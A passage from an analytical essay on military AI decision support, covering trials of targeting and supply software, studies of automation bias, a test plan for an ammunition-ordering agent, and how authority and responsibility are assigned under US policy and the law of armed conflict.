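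The people's score is oddly low for trained crews, perhaps partly because the DASH scenarios include ships, satellites and other services' weapons. After DASH 2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of them. A machine with data on every service's equipment would be a real help to such a crew, but crews using familiar equipment might gain less.

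DASH 3 barely tested weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, because the simulation could not fully represent it. Organisers instead announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. They saw no "hallucinations", meaning invented or irrelevant output from an AI model. This is encouraging, but readers cannot tell how rare hallucinations are without knowing how many outputs the organisers checked.

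### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three decisions in a larger trial called MASH. One program recommended what could be done about an object, another chose the means, and a third built the full plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes software from the Air Force Research Laboratory that passed data between different companies' programs.

Linking programs is closer to real work, but it lets errors accumulate. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A wrong result from the first program may also look more convincing once the other two have built a plan on it.

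Captain Adam Sochia, who took part, said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool they finished five or six in the same time. Some of the gain could come from the extra week of practice. To separate the tool's effect from that of practice, half the crews would have to start with the tool and half without it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was "ongoing" and reported only early trends.

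A later DASH trial again compared runs with and without the companies' software, and the laboratory's own program measured both as they happened. Henley gives none of the measurements in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The Air Force evidently has the data to show whether crews make better decisions with the software but has not published the comparison.

### What a small test can show

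If a program has a true error rate of *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent problems without an error is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Testers usually work out which error rates would produce a clean test record less than 5% of the time. They can then rule out those rates with 95% confidence.

| Independent problems, no errors | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
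| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A program that gets one order in seven wrong could still score perfectly on 20 problems. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 problems without an error. If one error turns up, they need about 4,700 problems in all.

Thousands of answers to the same 20 problems add little to a test. A program that ignores cloud will probably be wrong in most of its 300 answers to a problem with cloud, and in none of its answers to a problem with clear skies. The 300 answers show how the program handles that one problem, but the test still covers only 20 situations.

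A small random sample of test days can miss unusual conditions. If 5% of days are foggy and testers pick 20 days at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them is foggy. Testers should therefore deliberately include unusual conditions and report those results separately.

Comparing two error rates takes more cases than people expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a method that gets 4% of orders wrong and one that gets 2% wrong, testers need about 1,140 orders from each. But where errors do little harm and somebody notices them within the hour, 300 orders without an error may be enough to begin with.

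### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

A machine's good advice is useful only if people can tell it from bad advice. Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject advice they should have followed.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct published test on future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with time limits of ten or seven seconds. After answering, they usually received advice, which the researchers had randomly made right or wrong. The survey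 attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The cadets could then keep or change their answer.

The new study's comparison group came from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. The group consisted of the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The full survey suggested that people who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about experts.

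They then counted what happened in the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the picture for themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The percentages look small partly because they are shares of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right. For the rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model gives estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

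The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or some 258, should have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. If those were all real rejections, cadets refused correct advice almost nine times in ten. Much more likely, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The study is therefore useful evidence about following wrong advice, but its evidence about aversion is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

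The study also does not show why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI on average, but in the statistical model a person's background in AI did not predict errors. They were also better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds while the civilians got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

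Other limits matter as much. The two surveys were three years apart, and people's experience of AI changed a good deal in that time. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a little course credit, and 72% of those who did were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The cadets were also students rather than officers who had worked a month of night shifts. The design did not test errors of omission, because every participant answered before seeing any advice. This gap is serious for a supply headquarters, where the worst mistake may be failing to draft a necessary order.

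### Two experiments without automation bias

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, found the opposite tendency. It describes two experiments with a close copy of an AI decision support system that a military uses in targeting. According to its summary, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part and showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

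Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was largest when the strike would do much harm to civilians. More detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no sign of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, and argues that legal scholars have assumed automation bias in targeting without testing for it.

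The experiment shows that people judged a recommendation partly by its source. Approving fewer of the software's recommendations was algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the rejected ones deserved approval, and willingness to approve does not measure that. Officers in a supply headquarters would be doing the same if they approved a draft from a colleague but questioned an identical one from the agent. The extra questions would waste time if the agent were as reliable as the colleague, but save shells if it were less reliable.

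Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe Australian Army simulations that tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached friendly soldiers, and decided whether the rules allowed firing. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the decisions.

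The participants made mistakes that a correct label could have prevented. In one set of clips, they were right much less often when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle. They seem to have relied on what they saw instead of the labels. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels.

With only 81 participants, a finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a moderate one. In the clearer version of that set, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero compared with the average clip, but the margin of error ranges from lowering the odds of a right decision by about a third to raising them by about half.

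### Why the results differ

| Study | Could people check the advice? | What they decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, against the picture | Friendly or hostile aircraft, in seconds | Some followed wrong advice, civilians more often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Only through the information supplied | Whether to approve a strike | Less approval for the software's recommendations |
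| Dobos and colleagues | Yes, by watching the video | Whether the rules allowed firing | No clear effect of labels |

The tasks differed in how well people could judge for themselves without the machine's advice. A trainee who can see a camera can identify it without a label. A logistics officer has to rely on someone else's figure for the stock at a supply point 60 kilometres away, so the Australian result probably transfers poorly to stock reports. The harder rounds of the West Point study, which hid one of the aircraft's features, were closer to the officer's situation. The researchers left those rounds out of the error counts because participants had no way to check the advice.

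The stakes probably affect how much people trust machine advice. In the Israeli experiments, distrust of the software was greatest when the most civilians were at risk, and this comparison within one study is better evidence than a comparison between studies. If the pattern extends to supply, officers may closely check an order that strips a neighbouring battalion of shells but approve routine orders with little scrutiny. That would be a sensible use of attention, unless an order that looks routine is an exception.

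Less is known about time pressure. As the West Point rounds became harder, time was reduced and features were hidden together, so the effect of having less time cannot be separated from the effect of hidden features.

Experience with the particular machine may matter more than any of these. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, too little to get used to an adviser that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The remaining errors of a more accurate supply agent may therefore be harder to catch.

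Attitudes can also change quickly with use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic and came to regard some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* surveyed American officers and found that they questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical major war. Both accounts describe people's opinions of machines but don't measure how often people accept a wrong answer from one.

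People may rely on machine advice more or less in live work than they do in a survey. The War Zone recounts that in tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. A reader's comment beneath Schneier's article quotes *Black Box Warfare* on reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved a system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Public evidence cannot settle that dispute.

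Kahn and colleagues also present the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, a reading that the official inquiry does not support.

A supply headquarters cannot learn from studies of cadets or targeting officers whether its own staff will trust its agent too much or too little. The same officer may do both in one shift, ignoring a correct warning about a familiar road and accepting a wrong figure for a distant supply point.

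### Which remedies have support

Training is the most common recommendation, and the cadets' results are consistent with it. But nobody assigned the training at random, so the difference could also come from selection, motivation or skill at the task. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey is a reason to be careful with short courses, because if people who know a little about AI trust it most, an hour's introduction could turn distrust into overconfidence. Practice with the agent's actual mistakes seems more promising than general lessons about AI, though this is a judgement rather than a finding.

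Telling people how reliable the machine is can change what they do. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the young civilians hardly reacted to the description. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the description would have misled them, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random and "extensively tested" advice was no more likely to be correct.

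A statement of reliability therefore has to be true, recent and specific. "This software can make mistakes" may only lead people to ignore it, as perhaps happened in Australia. "Eight of the last 200 drafts were wrong, five of them on days when the plan had changed" is more useful to an officer.

Explanations have some experimental support. In the Israeli study, they reduced distrust of software and, according to the study's summary, led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But closing a gap in approval does not show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice as well as accept right advice, which is what a headquarters wants to know. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could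 increase misplaced trust. For a supply draft, "stock counted by hand at noon, supply point not confirmed since 06:00" gives the officer something to check, which a paragraph on how the agent weighs its sources probably does not.

People can also decide before they see the advice. Every West Point participant did this, and few then followed wrong advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show how much deciding first helped. People who decide first will probably also cling to their answer when the machine is right. Deciding first also takes time, and a planner who needs ten minutes to write an order cannot write one for every draft. To save time, the officer could note just a rough quantity and arrival time before opening the draft, then look again if the draft differs widely from those estimates.

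Planted errors are mistakes that testers deliberately put into drafts. Airport security staff face something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of harmless bags. None of the three military experiments tested whether planted errors keep people alert over weeks of work. They are more clearly useful for measurement, because the testers know which drafts are wrong and can count how many the officers catch. In ordinary work, nobody knows which drafts contain errors until later, if ever.

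Planting errors in drafts has two drawbacks. Officers who see more errors than usual may check more carefully, so the measured catch rate is probably a little too high. Planted drafts must also be kept from going out as real orders, or trucks will go to the wrong place.

### A test plan for a supply-ordering system

Suppose a headquarters wants to know whether its logistics officers should use an agent that drafts ammunition orders. The figures below are an example, and the commander should approve the real ones before the test begins.

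1. Define a wrong order. An order might be wrong if it would arrive late, bring too few shells or exceed what the battalion can store. It would be seriously wrong if guns with priority would run out, or if it took another battalion's shells without approval.
2. Collect 360 past situations that the programmers have never used. Make 300 of them ordinary and 60 unusual, with closed bridges, missing reports and changes of plan. Avoid taking many from the same week, because they may share a cause.
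3. Have the agent draft an order for each. Two experienced officers judge every order in the test without knowing whether a person, the agent or both wrote it.
4. Give the same situations to 12 logistics officers, 60 each. Every officer handles 30 alone and 30 with the agent's drafts. Half of the officers start alone and half start with the drafts, so that practice does not favour either method. Each situation goes to two officers, one working each way.
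5. Add four situations per officer with planted faults, 48 in all. In half of them the draft is wrong. In the other half the agent drafts nothing and gives no warning, although a battalion is about to run out. Leave these 48 out of the comparison in step 4.
6. If the results are good enough, use the agent for ordinary resupply for eight weeks, with an officer approving every order. Plant one faulty draft a day, with a block that stops it from being sent.

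The unaided work takes each officer about five hours at ten minutes an order, so the comparison takes roughly a day per officer.

| Question | What to count | Example of a passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the drafts good? | Wrong and seriously wrong drafts, with ordinary and unusual situations apart | No seriously wrong draft in the 300 ordinary situations |
| Do officers use them well? | Planted faults caught, missing orders noticed, correct drafts spoiled, minutes per review | At least half of each kind of fault caught; no more than 2% of correct drafts spoiled |
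| Do officers and agent do better together? | Wrong orders from officers alone, from unedited drafts, and from officers with drafts | Fewer wrong orders together than either way alone |
| Does it help the guns? | In the eight weeks, shells on hand when needed and hours from stock count to delivery | Fewer shortages, or equal shortages with less work |

With 360 orders each way, the test has almost a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the share of wrong orders from 10% to 4%, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%. If the officers catch 24 of the 48 planted faults, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Even if no serious errors occur in the 60 unusual situations, the true rate of serious errors in such situations could be as high as one in 20.

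Anyone on the staff should be able to halt the eight-week trial immediately if a seriously wrong order or a planted draft leaves the headquarters, if the agent exceeds its operating limits, or if the stop command fails. For smaller errors, the staff could check the drafts in separate batches of 50 and pause when a batch contains five or more wrong ones. An agent with a steady error rate of 4% would trigger a pause in about 5% of batches, and one whose rate had risen to 12% would do so in about 73%. Over six batches, the agent with the 4% rate has about a one-in-four chance of triggering at least one needless pause.

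If the officers miss more than half of the planted faults in any two weeks, the staff should reduce the number of drafts or change what the screen shows before continuing the test, even if every real order has been correct. They should not end the test early because of good results. If they check the figures every week and stop at the first favourable one, they will sometimes stop on a result that was good only by chance.

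After the programmers correct a fault, they should rerun the old situations to see whether the correction broke anything, then measure the error rate on new ones.

The results may favour different arrangements for different orders. If unedited drafts do better than reviewed ones in ordinary situations, the headquarters could replace approval with a veto there and have officers spend their time on exceptions. If officers alone do best in unusual situations, the agent should only collect the figures in those cases. The staff can also test how well officers recognise unusual situations by mixing the 60 with ordinary ones and counting how many the officers pick out before they see a draft.

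## Assigning authority and responsibility

Suppose the agent that drafts ammunition orders passes its tests, and the commander lets it send routine orders unless an officer stops them within 30 minutes. On Friday the river crossing is brought forward to noon, but the agent still uses the old rate of fire. It sends an ordinary order, which reaches the second battalion at midnight, more than five hours after the guns run out of shells.

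At noon there was still time to borrow shells from a neighbouring battalion. Several people could have seen that this was necessary, and an inquiry would have to decide what each of them should be held responsible for.

### Tracing the order

| Who | Their part | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Permitted the agent to send orders until Sunday | Signed on a quiet day and left the permission in place when the crossing moved |
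| Logistics staff | Set the operating limits | Capped the shells per day but set no trigger for a change in the fire plan |
| Operations staff, who own the fire plan | Keep the expected rate of fire current | Changed the plan at 10:00 but did not update the agent's data until 14:00 |
| Duty officer | Stop wrong orders | Let this one go |
| Developer | Build and test the software | Let the program reuse an old rate without showing its age |

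Some of these failures mattered more than others. If the operations staff had entered the new rate at 10:00, the agent would have had the right figure. A warning about the age of the rate would have helped only if the duty officer had read it. The officer received 20 drafts in the half hour. Checking one against the fire plan takes three minutes, so there was time to check ten, and the officer had about an even chance of reaching the one that mattered.

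The duty officer failed to stop the order, but this explains little, because the commander had given the officer twice as many drafts as one person can check. An inquiry should ask the same questions about the commander, the developer and the officer: what they knew, what they could have done about it, and whether that would have got shells to the guns.

### Authority, cause, liability and explanation

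People use "responsible" to mean several things. One is authority, the right to make a decision or to let someone else make it. The commander had authority over Friday's order, even without seeing it, and the developer did not.

A person is causally responsible for a result if their act or omission contributed to it. The clerk who updated the rate four hours late may have contributed more than anyone else, despite having no say in whether the headquarters used an agent.

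Legal liability means that a court, a disciplinary body or a contract can impose a penalty or a payment. A late delivery of shells is not a war crime, but under US military law the duty officer could face a charge of dereliction. Prosecutors would have to show that the officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. An officer who checked ten drafts in 30 minutes has a good defence. The developer's liability depends largely on the contract.

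Someone who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to explain. The commander has to explain why an agent could send orders on the day of a crossing, even if allowing it was reasonable at the time. The operations staff have to explain the four-hour delay. An agent can produce a record of its inputs, but it has no duty to explain them.

An inquiry that treats all of these as one question may stop once it has found somebody to punish. If it finds nobody to punish, it may conclude that nobody has anything to explain.

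Developers' share of responsibility may change as governments take more control over what the software does. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon has moved to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A vendor that cannot refuse a use is less responsible when a commander chooses an unsuitable one, but it is still responsible for faults in the software and for what it told the buyer about the software's limits.

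### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known American rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version took effect on 25 January of that year but may no longer be current. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that.

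It is not clear whether the department met the deadline. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the directive's senior review as current on 23 September, but an update could have kept that review. Anyone who must comply with the directive in December 2026 should check the department's website for a newer text.

The 2023 version of the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every engagement.

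| System | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Agent that orders shells | Outside, because it is not a weapon system |
| Driverless truck without weapons | Outside, as an unarmed platform |
| Program that isolates infected computers | Outside, as a cyberspace capability |
| Separate software that ranks possible targets for an officer | Unclear; depends on whether it counts as part of a weapon system |
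| Weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected | Inside, but exempt from senior review |
| Supervised system defending a crewed ship or base against fast or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment | Inside, but exempt from senior review |
| Other weapon that selects and engages targets by itself | Inside, and usually needs senior review |

Senior review requires three top officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon can stay within limits of time and area, that operators can understand its controls, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the process when the military need is urgent.

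The exemption for supervised defence appears to cover the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis when they protect a base or a ship. Designers must still test these systems and give operators clear displays. The exemption does not necessarily mean that the risk is low, since Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Decision support systems are hard to classify because the definitions concern what a weapon does after someone activates it. Software that finds and ranks targets may strongly influence an attack while leaving an officer to select the targets and a separate weapon to fire. The directive covers such functions when they are part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, including pointing out possible targets to operators and ranking the ones they have selected. But it relies on the department's dictionary to define "weapon system", so two offices could classify the same program differently.

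CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring the most consequential software under review. But the definition would need a clear limit, because a program that forecasts how many shells a target list will require also uses targeting data. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing categories, which people often confuse, sometimes with dangerous results. The update would be most useful to a headquarters if it stated plainly whether a program that only recommends targets needs review, and at what level.

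In a letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by targeting recommendations, and whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. Outsiders have little evidence of how well the existing process works. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

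### Rules for systems outside the directive

The agent that orders shells still operates under ordinary military authority, security rules and the terms of its contract. The Department of Defense's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which are repeated in the directive, are also broad enough to cover it. They make personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI, but do not specify who is responsible for a late delivery. They also call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

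The June memorandum fills less of this gap than its wording suggests. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But the clause that makes commanders "responsible and accountable" concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. It would not help an inquiry into Friday's order divide responsibility between the commander and the staff.

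Another clause in the White House memorandum, more useful to a supply headquarters, directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the agency that runs the contract passes on notice of a change, the owner of the supply agent can test the new version before it writes any orders.

Updates also make formal reviews difficult. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than building its successor, and that small changes to the training data can alter its behaviour. They propose placing legal and operational advisers in defence companies, at each company's discretion, so that review runs alongside development. This could reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. It could also make the advisers reluctant to criticise a design they helped to shape,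 so someone else should decide whether to give it final approval.

### The UN talks

International rules specific to autonomous weapons are further away. On 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) both report that opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the deal. The agreement does not settle whether the eventual measures will be binding, and it creates no new duty for a headquarters now.

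Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN's expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer phrase allows for less human involvement when a ship intercepts a missile at sea than when a force attacks in a town. But it does not specify how much involvement is appropriate in either case, so states could agree on the wording and keep very different practices. An instrument on lethal weapons would probably exclude supply agents, as the American directive does.

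### Verification and precaution

The law of armed conflict applies whatever tools a force uses. Its main rules on planning attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Under the protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. As far as feasible, they must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

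These duties fall on people, but the protocol does not forbid them to check with software. Whether they may rely on its result depends on what they know about it. A label from a program with a good record in similar conditions, based on pictures taken that morning, is some evidence, and much stronger than the same label from an untested program using undated pictures, even if the two look identical on the screen.

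"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ten-minute check is impossible when an incoming missile leaves ten seconds, but feasible when an attack on a building can wait until evening, however quickly the software produced its recommendation. A staff that works too fast for anyone to check the recommendations, without a military reason for doing so, would have a poor argument that verification was not feasible.

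The duty to cancel an attack also affects delegation, because new information has to reach a person or machine that can stop the attack. A commander who lets a weapon operate where it can't receive updates has to judge beforehand how long the original information will remain good enough.

### From supply to the use of force

Ordering shells is not an attack, so the duties of verification do not apply to it. But supply and scheduling decisions affect what people can verify and which precautions they can take later.

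Suppose a supply point can send 2,080 unguided shells at 14:00, or a mixed load that includes 200 guided ones at 17:00. An agent set only to minimize delivery time chooses the earlier load. That evening the battalion has no guided shells, and its commander must decide whether to attack an enemy position near houses. A choice that looked like transport planning has removed the precaution of using a more accurate shell, though the commander may still be able to wait, use another unit or call off the attack.

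Scheduling can have a similar effect. A program that saves one tanker flight by cancelling a reconnaissance flight may leave planners with pictures three days old instead of three hours old. In network defence, isolating the computer that holds the no-strike list can leave staff working from an old copy.

The protocol also requires, more broadly, constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. How far this rule applies to supply is debatable, but a headquarters can act on the risk without settling that question. It can require the agent to ask before any order that would leave a battalion with fewer than 50 guided shells, or any schedule that would remove the last observation of a planned target. The officers who plan attacks should help write these requirements, because the logistics staff may not know which shortages matter.

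### The September hearing and the Minab strike

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that people have less time to intervene as software does more of the identifying and recommending of targets. Their concern extends beyond weapons that select and engage targets by themselves to the decision support systems that may fall outside the directive.

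The warning is plausible because checking keeps up with recommendations only if enough people are available. If each check takes six minutes, 40 recommendations an hour would occupy four people full-time, and the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders aim for would occupy 100. But to show that targeting has outpaced verification in practice, investigators would need the actual number of recommendations, the time people spent checking them and how often a check changed the decision.

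A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, earlier in 2026 has also become part of the public debate about AI-assisted targeting. We cannot tell from the witnesses' general warning whether AI, old data or something else led to that strike. An official finding would have to establish how the site got on a target list, when anyone last checked how the building was used, which software handled the information, and what the people who approved the strike saw. Without findings on those points, it would be premature to name AI or old data as the cause.

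The remedy depends on what caused the error. If a database still listed a school as a military building, officers who used the same database might have approved the target even with more time to review it. If the data were right and software misread them, an officer with time to check might have caught the error. If a planner entered the wrong coordinates, neither outdated data nor faulty software would explain the error.

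### Meaningful human control

Many diplomats and researchers have used the term "meaningful human control" for the control people should keep when machines take part in the use of force. The argument for it is that someone must answer for the use of force, and that it is unfair to hold people accountable for what they could neither foresee nor influence. The person responsible therefore needs enough information, time and power to affect the result. If a machine's design or speed takes these away, the military should change the machine or not use it in that way.

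NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a report on meaningful human control of military AI on 14 January 2026. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), its researchers treat control as belonging to a whole system of people, organisations and technology, which needs attention throughout the life of the AI, not only at the moment of decision. They list 17 possible approaches, including technical design practices, measures to help people follow events and training for organisations.

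Under this view, an inquiry into Friday's order would examine the logistics staff's missing trigger and the developer's old data as well as the duty officer. That breadth is also a risk, because if everyone from designer to operator has some control, each can claim that someone else had the meaningful part. The approach works only if somebody writes down who controls what.

### Meaningful human command

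Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead of "meaningful human control". They argue that people move from controlling machines to commanding them as the machines become more autonomous. In their view, meaningful human control assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them, so it limits what a force can do with more capable machines. Armed forces already use mission command to delegate to subordinates they cannot watch, and Hepworth and colleagues would base the relationship with machines on the same practice.

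This argument's strength is that commanders already answer in this way for events they did not see. A commander who sent an untrained lieutenant on a difficult task would have to explain the choice, and so would one who gave a difficult task to an untested agent.

A machine cannot contribute everything a human subordinate does. A lieutenant can question an order, refuse an unlawful one and face a court afterwards. Australian doctrine, on which Hepworth and colleagues draw, treats disciplined initiative as a duty. A machine has no such duties, so the responsibility a lieutenant would have carried must pass to other people, or no one will hold it.

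Their criticism of control is fair when applied to the view that a person must be able to intervene at every moment, but less fair when applied to the NATO researchers' version, which includes what people do long before the machine acts.

### When communications fail

A convoy of driverless trucks can serve as an example for comparing the two ideas. It is instructed to deliver 2,080 shells to the second battalion by midnight, use either of two approved roads, and turn back if both are closed. At 20:00 it loses its link to headquarters. At 21:00 the battalion moves ten kilometres north. At 22:00 the convoy detects that the eastern road is full of civilians leaving the area.

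If control means that somebody can intervene at any moment, the convoy has to stop at 20:00, leaving the guns without shells and the trucks in the open. If control includes limits that people set and tested beforehand, the convoy can continue. It can switch to the western road at 22:00 because the staff approved that choice. But it will arrive at an empty position unless somebody foresaw that the battalion might move. A simple instruction for that case would be to wait 30 minutes at the delivery point and then return to the last checkpoint.

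Under meaningful human command, the convoy would continue after the link failed because the commander had already given it a purpose and limits. A human convoy leader who found the position empty would probably ask at a checkpoint where the battalion had gone. The commander cannot assume that the trucks will do the same, and is responsible for sending them without that ability.

In practice, both ideas give the trucks much the same instructions, but they differ when something happens that nobody foresaw. Supporters of control would have reason to make the convoy stop, while supporters of command would have reason to let it continue as long as its purpose and limits still seemed to fit the situation. Continuing is often less harmful when the convoy is carrying shells, but stopping is safer for a weapon, because people may have learned something since the link failed that would oblige them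 to cancel its mission.

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and area must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If it has lost its link to the operator, it cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. But a weapon that can still keep to those limits does not have to stop just because it has lost the link.

A headquarters can use the idea of command to identify who answers for the delegation, and the idea of control to check whether that person had any real influence. The test is whether anything would have happened differently if the commander had objected beforehand, or the duty officer at the time.

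### A written delegation

A commander who lets a machine act should set out the terms in a document short enough for a new duty officer to read at the start of a shift. The document for the supply agent might contain these entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the guns supplied during routine operations |
| Limits | 2,500 shells a day from two named supply points; no shells from another battalion |
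| Duration | Until Sunday at 18:00, or until the fire plan changes, if that is sooner |
| Owner | A named logistics officer and a deputy, with the name of the commander who signed |
| Return to a person | Expected fire rises by half; the rate is more than four hours old; fewer than 50 guided shells would remain; more than ten drafts are waiting; the link has been down for an hour |
| Records | The order, the age of each input, the software version, what the officer saw and for how long |
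| Review date | Sunday at noon, and before any new software version goes into use |
| Power to revoke | The commander, the owner or the duty officer, each acting alone |

Before signing, the commander should find out how many shells the agent could misdirect if the link failed, and weigh that against the harm of a pause that leaves the guns without ammunition.

Friday's case shows a weakness in this draft. The fire plan changed at 10:00, but the agent's data did not change until 14:00, so a trigger inside the software would have used the old rate and done nothing. The trigger based on the age of the rate might have worked if the software had recorded when the staff last confirmed it. It would be safer to require the operations officer to telephone the owner whenever the fire plan changes, and to write that duty into the operations staff's procedures. The owner can then suspend the agent without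 waiting for the data.

The duty officer should be able to revoke an agent's authority without proving that something is wrong. Suspending a supply agent for an hour usually does little harm, and an officer who must first prove a fault will act later. If suspending an agent could do serious harm, as with one that defends a network, the document should also state what will replace it.

### Whether paperwork protects the wrong people

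A sceptic can object that such a document mainly protects whoever signs it. For example, a commander might sign a document that requires an officer to review every order. If the agent then produces more orders than anyone can review, and the officer misses one, the commander could present the document at the inquiry and the officer would have no defence. More careful wording would make it easier to show that the officer had broken the requirement.

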